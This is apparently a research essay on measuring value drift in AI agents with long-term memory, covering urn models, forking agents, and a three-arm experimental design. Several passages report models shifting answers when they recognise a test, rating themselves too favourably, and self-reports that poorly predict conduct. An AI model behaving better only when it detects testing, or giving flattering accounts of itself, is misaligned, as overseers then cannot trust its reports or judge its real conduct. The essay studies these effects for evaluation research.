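As with freezing, an agent in the urn model can look more reliable while it drifts. Its first two answers agree 68% of the time, compared with 52% for an agent without memory.

The urn model assumes that the agent remembers every answer and weights them all equally. If an agent read only its five most recent answers, its probability of answering "Yes" would keep moving between 0.17 and 0.89 throughout testing. The model also assumes that a remembered "Yes" makes another "Yes" more likely. If an agent took a repeated question as a sign that its first answer was wrong, its answers would tend to alternate instead.

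### What would move the average

The average stays at 0.60 in the urn because the memory records each answer exactly as the agent gave it and gives "Yes" and "No" the same weight. Real memory systems may record answers inexactly and weight "Yes" and "No" differently.

The average can move if memory systems drop the hedges from answers. Suppose every copy replies, "Probably, unless someone stood to be badly hurt", which accurately reflects the 0.60 tendency. If each memory system shortens this to "I keep my promises", every copy stores a firm "Yes". The probability then rises in all copies at once, to 0.733 after one wave, 0.80 after two and 0.87 after four. Averaging over many copies would not remove this drift, because the error always goes in the same direction. The risk is realistic, since one of the agents that Chen and colleagues audited usually dropped the limits users had put on an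 arrangement, and memory systems also recorded proposals as settled facts.

Coupling can have the same result when nearly all copies give the same answer to a neighbouring question. If almost every copy agrees that honesty matters, and agreeing makes a "Yes" about promises more likely, each wave will push all the copies towards "Yes". If the coupling is negative, each wave will push them all towards "No".

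Probes that ask for a reason may have a larger effect, because the agent then saves an argument along with its answer. If a justified answer has a weight of 3 instead of 1, one "Yes" raises the probability to 0.84 and one "No" lowers it to 0.24. The copies' probabilities spread apart faster, but their average is still 0.60. The average moves if the reasons on one side are more persuasive on rereading. With a weight of 3 for a justified "Yes" and 1 for a justified "No", it rises to 0.66 after one wave. This is plausible because GPT-4o's ratings moved towards whichever side it argued for in the Putin essays, although those essays were much longer than the sentence or two a value probe usually asks for.

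### Recognising a questionnaire

A model's answers can also change because it recognises that it is taking a test. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new conversation for each batch. When GPT-4 saw 20 items at a time instead of one, its scores moved towards traits people usually admire. On a five-point scale, conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change was 0.82 points, or 1.2 human standard deviations.

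From five randomly chosen items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized that the questions came from a personality survey with over 90% accuracy, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey changed its answers about as much as showing it five questions at once. Paraphrasing the items didn't reduce the change. Reversing their wording roughly halved it, so a habit of agreeing with statements may explain part of the change, but not all of it.

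The models in that study all date from early 2024 or earlier. The larger and newer ones were more biased, so there is some reason to expect the bias in current models, but its size may differ. In 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues still listed the bias among the known distortions of models' self-reports.

Memory could turn this bias into apparent drift. Salecha and colleagues limited what a model saw by starting a new conversation for each batch, but an agent's notes can bring the earlier questions back. In January the office assistant gets one question about promises, which could come from anyone. By June its notes may list several questions about promises, honesty and loyalty, all from the same researcher, and it may give the answers a good colleague would give. The change would go in the same direction in every copy, so averaging across copies wouldn't remove it. It could occur even if the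 assistant still treated its colleagues' confidences as it did before.

Telling the agent in every wave that it is taking a test would keep its recognition of the test constant. The prompts in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* do this by describing the testing task at the start of each administration. For the office assistant, this would remove one source of false drift between January and June, but both scores might then make it look better than it behaves when nobody is testing it.

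## What a drift measure should count, and how to separate the effects

A researcher who calls a drift score "artificial" may mean that it doesn't match how the agent behaves, or that the researcher's own questions produced it. These are separate complaints. When the January question made the office assistant stricter about promises, its answer and its conduct changed together, so the score was accurate even though the question had caused the change. But if the assistant only repeats a 2 from its notes, that answer may not reflect how it treats promises at work. Researchers have to compare answers with conduct to find out whether a score is accurate, and tested agents with untested ones to find out whether the questions caused it.

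### Three answers to one question

The assistant's June answer depends on which of its records it can read:

| Quantity | What the agent can read in June | Who needs to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare-model answer | Its standing instructions only | Someone choosing between models |
| Memory-free answer | Its instructions and the notes from its work | A developer who wants to know what months of work do to agents that nobody tests |
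| Full-memory answer | All of that, plus the records of earlier tests | The colleagues who deal with this particular agent |

The assistant had just started work in January, so its answer of 2 was also its bare-model answer. The bare-model answer is still 2 in June because nobody has changed the weights. The memory-free answer has risen to 4, while the full-memory answer is 2. A researcher who compared only the bare-model and full-memory answers would conclude that five months of memories had made no difference.

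*DRIFTLENS* (2026) compares a model's answers without memory to its answers when it can see facts about the user. The experimenters asked four models questions with no correct answer, added self-descriptions of the user from ten categories, and tracked the values the models expressed at each step of their reasoning. Irrelevant self-descriptions shifted those values by a medium to large amount, beyond each model's ordinary noise. This shows that memory affects the values a model expresses, but the comparison doesn't track change over time, so it doesn't measure drift.

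The usual comparison between waves mixes two of the quantities. In the first wave, in January, the agent has no test records, so its full-memory and memory-free answers are the same. By the second wave, in June, they may differ. Subtracting the January score from the June score therefore subtracts a memory-free answer from a full-memory one, and the result combines the effect of the agent's work with the effect of the test.

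### Contamination or commitment

Comparing memory-free answers in both waves avoids this, but it means setting aside something the agent remembers. The case for doing so treats the January answer as contamination:

1. A drift measure should show how an agent's work changes what it values.
2. The record of the January answer exists only because a researcher asked.
3. Reading the record changes the June answer.
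4. So the researcher should remove the record before measuring drift.

Experiments with factual questions and with Lee and Park's dilemmas support the claim that a visible earlier answer changes the next one, although neither used answers about values that an agent had saved for months. The claim about the record's origin is less decisive than it looks. If a new colleague had asked in January whether the assistant could keep something quiet, and the assistant had saved exactly the same note, most people would count that note among its working memories, yet its effect in June would be the same.

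The researcher's question is special because untested copies never receive it. Removing the record is right if the researcher wants to learn about those copies. But if the company plans to question this assistant every quarter for as long as it runs, the questions are part of its normal use, and removing the record of them makes forecasts of its behavior less accurate.

The best argument for treating memory's effect as contamination is that the effect can come from chance. In the urn model, saving one random answer is enough to give identical copies different opinions, and a commitment should have a better basis than a random draw.

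The opposing case runs as follows:

1. An agent's values include the commitments it has made, as well as the answers it would work out afresh.
2. An agent can make a commitment by answering a question about its values.
3. The assistant made one in January, and it is still the assistant's own in June.
4. So an assistant without the record is an agent that has lost one of its values, and its answer is the misleading one.

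The first claim is hard to reject, since making a promise gives a person a new reason to act. The second is more plausible for a recorded resolution than for a recorded answer of just "2", so a drift measure can't treat the two kinds of record alike.

The third claim holds only if the June assistant is the same agent as the January one. Letta, a company that makes software for agents with long-term memory, wants agents to see themselves that way. Its Context Constitution requires an agent to treat its past as its own experience and its memory as something it formed itself. Letta lists it as a failure when a model finds a relevant memory but still answers from its general training. By that standard, the memory-free answer comes from a badly designed agent.

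Letta tested models against 17 rules drawn from this document. In each test, another model played a user who spent up to 20 turns pressing the agent to disown its memory or identity, and GPT-5.5 judged whether it did. Nearly every model described itself as something that ends with the conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted best, and Letta's instructions reduced violations in every model. Even with them, an Opus 4.7 agent eventually agreed that its memories were "NOT written by past-me through lived conversation".

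In that test the statement was correct, because the scenario had supplied the memories. An agent that accepts every note in its memory as its own would also accept a false one. Letta sells persistent agents, and its rules express its view of how agents should behave, so they can't establish that a particular questionnaire answer is a commitment. But the rules may affect how much an answer influences the next one. If a model repeats an earlier answer because the answer is its own, instructing it to treat its past as its own could make it repeat its answers more often.

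### Conduct when nobody asks

A commitment should affect what an agent does when nobody asks about it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, give reasons not to infer this from the agent's ability to recall the commitment. They gave agents a written identity, including a name, a "parent" agent, a mission, a set of values and a way of addressing a collaborator, and tested them in new conversations. Across 16 invented identities and three GPT-5.6 models, the agents named their parent in all 48 cases when asked directly, but in only one of 48 when asked to describe themselves in four sentences.

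The wording of the request explains much of the difference. For eight of the identities, Zhao and Zhao kept the four-sentence format but explicitly asked for the name, parent and form of address, and the number of self-descriptions containing all three rose from none to seven. So the agents could state these facts, but a general question didn't prompt them to. An office task that never mentions promises might likewise not prompt an agent to use its January answer. However, leaving a parent's name out of a self-description is a mild failure, and it doesn't show that the agents would ignore their values when making a decision.

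Zhao and Zhao tested decisions with matched pairs. Two agents with opposite values face the same choice, and they pass only if they choose differently and each follows its own values. A researcher could test the office assistant in the same way, using three copies. One keeps the January note, one has no such note, and one has a note with the opposite answer. Each copy handles a case in which one colleague has asked it not to mention that a meeting is cancelled, and another asks it to book a train to that meeting. Nobody mentions promises, and the researcher records whether the assistant warns the traveller.

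Suppose the note changes the questionnaire answer by 20 percentage points and the rate of warnings by one point. Then the note is supplying an answer to the questionnaire and should not count as a value. If it changes both by similar amounts, it guides the assistant's work and should count. One note among many could guide the work this way. When Dabas and colleagues varied the share of biased memories that an agent read, even a small share caused nearly the maximum shift in its tool settings.

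The outcome should be something a program can check, such as whether the assistant sent a warning. Zhao and Zhao had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 grade the same 768 replies on a five-step scale, and their grades matched only 48.3% of the time.

Passing the test would not show where the value came from, since a note that a researcher planted could also pass. A recalled answer can therefore be both a commitment that the agent acts on and a product of the testing. A measure that recorded only one of these would lose information.

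### Testing a copy and throwing it away

Both comparisons require several copies of the same agent. A fork is a copy of an agent's full state that a researcher can test and discard while the original continues unaffected. Ding, Yu and colleagues used forks in *CONTEXTECHO* (2026) to study the effect of long programming sessions on how a model talks about itself. Volunteers donated 57 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, the longest of which had 2,484 user messages.

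The method is simple for a model whose state is all in its context. The experimenters copy the session up to a chosen point, add a question, record the reply and discard the copy. The question never enters the original session, so it can't affect later measurements. One question is "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A fresh chatbot typically replies that it has no preferences, while a model deep in a session may pick Python.

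A long context can change replies whatever it contains, so the experimenters also put each question after meaningless filler text with the same length and pattern of turns. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the manner of an assistant). The drift gap is the average difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\bar{J}_p^{\,\text{filler}} - \bar{J}_p^{\,\text{real}}\big]$$

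Here $P$ is the set of questions, and $\bar{J}_p$ is the average rating of the replies to question $p$. A positive gap means the model sounded less like a standard assistant after the real session than after the filler.

On one representative session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.05 for Claude Opus 4.1. Questions such as what the capital of France is produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models checked. However, the session came from Claude, so most of the models were reading another model's words as if they were their own earlier turns.

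The larger test covered all 57 sessions but relied mainly on one model, Claude Sonnet 5. The average gap was 0.165 with the main judge but ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 with five judges from different model families. Ding and colleagues therefore put more weight on the ranking of models than on the size of the gap. In a later test on ten sessions, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

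The shift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Sessions with shuffled content, or from unrelated work, produced about the same shift as the real session. A researcher who takes a January baseline in an empty conversation and a June score in the middle of a long one could therefore record a change that any working conversation would have caused within an hour. To avoid this, both measurements need a similar amount of ordinary context.

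The choice of filler text can also change the measured drift. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) tracked a single long-running agent and found that its responses became more uniform as its context filled with the same repeated bureaucratic text. With varied padding, the effect did not appear at context lengths up to 150,000 tokens. In the ContextEcho data, the average gap was 0.200 against one content-free reference and 0.684 against another, so the choice of control changed the result more than threefold.

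Ding and colleagues also showed that a short exchange left in a session can affect later replies, which is why a question should not stay in the original session. They inserted one exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and demonstrated a terse reply. In tests on ten sessions, ratings rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3, and the effect was still strong after 100 further messages. Exchanges of the same form about unrelated topics, such as unit conversion, raised ratings to between 1.90 and 2.16. Stating the instruction twice, without the demonstration, worked as well as the full exchange.

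The reset is large partly because the reminder tells the model to deny having preferences and the questions then ask about its preferences. But a value questionnaire is also a short exchange about what the agent is like. If 78 tokens can reset an agent's manner for 100 messages, a researcher can't assume that a questionnaire has no effect on the agent's later answers. These experiments measured manner, though, and a model can go from answering "I don't have preferences" to answering "Python" without any change in how it would treat a colleague's secret.

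An agent with persistent memory has more state to copy. In the benchmark *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) copy both the agent's memory and the simulated world it works in. Four simulated users each spend 99 sessions, covering four months, with a personal assistant. Their reactions show how they like to be helped, for instance whether the assistant should confirm before acting. Each test of what the assistant has learned runs on a separate copy, and the experimenters discard anything the test writes to memory or changes in the world.

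The benchmark measures whether agents learn users' preferences, not what agents value, but its results show a problem that could also affect comparisons of agents with and without a record. Three memory systems that search for relevant entries supplied a usable preference in only 7 of 334 sampled tests, while a system that loads its whole memory file did so in 60 of 111. In the cases Li and colleagues traced, the search-based systems had stored the preference but failed to retrieve it. If an agent never retrieves its January record, its answers will be the same with and without it, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the agent had read its old answer and ignored it.

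### A design with three arms

If a researcher can fork the agent, tests on discarded copies give the memory-free answer in every wave, and the original never sees a question. That is enough for measuring drift. It can't show how much ordinary testing distorts the results, which researchers need to know to interpret studies that did leave records. For that, the design needs some agents that remember being tested:

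1. In January, the researcher forks the office assistant, asks the question about promises on the fork, and discards the fork. This gives the baseline.
2. The researcher makes two copies that carry on working. One answers the questionnaire in the ordinary way and saves whatever it normally saves. The other never sees it.
3. Both copies do the same work until June.
4. In June, the researcher forks the tested copy twice and deletes the test records from one fork. Both forks and the untested copy then answer the question.

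A single assistant has a single January answer, so the researcher repeats the procedure with many assistants and compares the shares that say "Yes". The baseline here is 0.80, and the numbers are invented:

| Arm | Before June | Test records in June | Share answering "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tested in January | Available | 0.70 |
| B | Tested in January | Removed | 0.50 |
| C | Never tested | None | 0.55 |

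The drift that a simple repeated test would report is the difference between arm A and the baseline $y_0$. It splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{y_A - y_0}_{-0.10} = \underbrace{(y_C - y_0)}_{-0.25} + \underbrace{(y_A - y_B)}_{+0.20} + \underbrace{(y_B - y_C)}_{-0.05}$$

The work alone lowered the share by 0.25, which is the drift in agents that nobody tests. Recalling the January answer raised it by 0.20, and the other after-effects of testing lowered it by 0.05. The simple test would have shown less than half of the real change. Comparing only arms A and C would show that testing raised the share by 0.15 in total, but not that this total combines a rise of 0.20 and a fall of 0.05.

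The −0.05 needs an explanation, because the agents in arm B can't read their January answers. Being asked about promises may have led them to write more notes about later cases in which a promise did harm, and those notes survive the deletion. Tallam (2026) reports a similar leftover effect in *Layered Mutability*. Tallam changed an agent's written self-description from careful to decisive, let it collect memories of users who rewarded speed, and then restored the old description. The agent's decisiveness score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 68% of the shift remained.

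That test used five tasks and one model, and the memories contained a reason to be decisive. Tallam followed it with a pilot on two other models, using neutral technical notes as the memories. Replies again stayed far from the original ones after the description was restored. But the pilot had no condition that restored the description and also cleared the memory, so Tallam couldn't tell a lasting effect of the memories from the effect of having any extra text in the context. In the three-arm design, deleting a record also shortens the memory, so arm B should get a neutral note of equal length in its place, such as one about a researcher who asked for the office's opening hours.

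Deleting the original entry leaves part of the January answer behind if the memory system has merged that answer into a general note about honesty. Some of the effect of recall will then look like an after-effect of testing, so the researcher has to search for paraphrases and log what each fork reads. Wiping the whole memory would remove too much, because arm B would then give the bare-model answer.

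The +0.20 has several possible sources too. Arm A's agents can see their old answer, but they can also see that someone has questioned them before, and may answer differently because they recognise a test. Another fork could keep the January question and blank out the reply. If its score matched arm B's, the effect would come from the old answer itself. The researcher should also compare how much individual agents vary in each arm, because in the urn model, testing makes copies diverge without changing their average.

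Comparing matched agents with and without memory has some precedent. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to test whether agents learn, recommends what it calls interventional panels. These combine repeated tests with an event log and pair each agent that keeps its state with one whose state the researcher resets. The review covers skills and knowledge, and none of the studies discussed here has run the three-arm design on values.

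### Planting the opposite answer

The three arms show how much recall shifted the average, but not how often an agent repeats an earlier answer it finds. A planted answer can show this, as in the even-number test. In a fourth arm, the researcher forks the tested agents and replaces the January record with a planted "No" in the same format.

According to the carry-rate model, a planted "No" should reduce the share answering "Yes" from the memory-free 0.50 to $(1-c) \times 0.50$, where $c$ is the carry rate. Suppose the share turns out to be 0.17. Then

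$$c = 1 - \frac{0.17}{0.50} = 0.66$$

so the agents repeat a recalled answer about two-thirds of the time. This gives a check on the model. In January, 80% of the agents saved a "Yes", so arm A should score 0.66 × 0.80 + 0.34 × 0.50 = 0.70, as it does. If arm A had scored 0.60 instead, the agents would be treating planted answers differently from their own, or the model would be wrong.

Planting a "Yes" in another set of forks makes the estimate more robust, because the difference between the two planted arms is $c$ whatever the memory-free answer is. The model predicts a "Yes" share of $c + (1-c) \times 0.50 = 0.83$ in the new arm. Attributing the same planted answers to a different assistant would then show how much of their influence depends on the agent taking them as its own.

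The memory software can spoil this test. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) points out that two memory systems can be equally accurate even though one overwrites old entries when new evidence arrives and the other keeps them until someone corrects them. If the researcher plants the "No" through a conversation, the second kind of system may keep both answers, and the agent will read a contradiction. Editing the stored file avoids this, but many commercial products don't allow it. Armstrong's method of editing the model's internal activity is no substitute, because it also changed answers to questions that he asked on their own.

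### Where the design stops working

The design assumes that an agent's memory consists of text. If the developer also trains the model on its own records, the January answer may end up in the weights, and deleting a note would not remove it from there. Arm C would then need its own training run on records that never included the test. Blandfort and Pawar found that training models on records of their own behaviour changed that behaviour, so the effect could be more than slight.

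Developers also change agents for reasons unrelated to testing. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that developers routinely replace a deployed agent's underlying model and clear or move its memory, which most benchmarks leave out. If the model is replaced in April, the −0.25 in the example includes the effect of the new model. The researcher can isolate that effect by saving the January memory and running it on both the old and the new model, if the old one is still available.

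A fork copies the agent but not the people around it. The assistant's colleagues remember what it told them, and they can't work with two copies at once without getting two replies to every message. If the untested copy instead receives a recording of the messages sent to the tested copy, its colleagues will be reacting to things it never did. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by building a simulated world with 83 tools, which made the test less realistic. *Always-On Agents*, the survey by Ding and colleagues, found no family of benchmarks that requires an agent to manage its stored state, act on it and recover from bad memories in one test. A researcher would therefore have to build much of the environment from scratch.

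Forking hides the test from the original agent, but the fork still sees a question. In the ContextEcho experiments, each question followed a notice to set the coding task aside for a moment. A model that behaves better when a prompt looks like a test will do so on a fork too. Because all the arms get the same June question, this bias partly cancels when the researcher compares them, but not when the researcher compares the fork's answer with the agent's everyday conduct.

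The number of agents needed depends on which effect the researcher wants to detect. With independent groups, an 80% chance of detecting the 0.20 effect of recall takes about 90 agents per arm. For the 0.05 after-effect, it takes about 1,560. The questions are cheap, since Ding and colleagues paid $17.58 for 300 graded replies, but the months of work between them take a long time to run. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, one session takes 10 to 20 minutes, so a four-month history takes 16 to 31 hours. Ninety agents, each with a tested and an untested copy, would take 2,800 to 5,600 hours to run, although many of them could run at once.

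All of this separates the causes of a change in the agent's answers, but in every arm those answers may be a poor guide to its conduct. Blandfort and Pawar's finding about pushback held on average across all nine of their tests, which ranged from bias to lying under pressure. The correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was 0.04 when they saw only a description of the situation, 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, and 0.28 when they answered for AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (correlation 0.35). A questionnaire may therefore mostly measure what a model has learned about AI assistants, and that knowledge would hardly change even if the agent's handling of promises did.

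The models also rated themselves too favorably. Where a high rate was harmful, their estimates were 0.15 lower for themselves than for agents in general. Subtracting one arm from another would remove this bias if it were constant, but not if the January record made the assistant more concerned to appear trustworthy. That possibility is another reason to give every arm the task with the cancelled meeting as well as the questionnaire.
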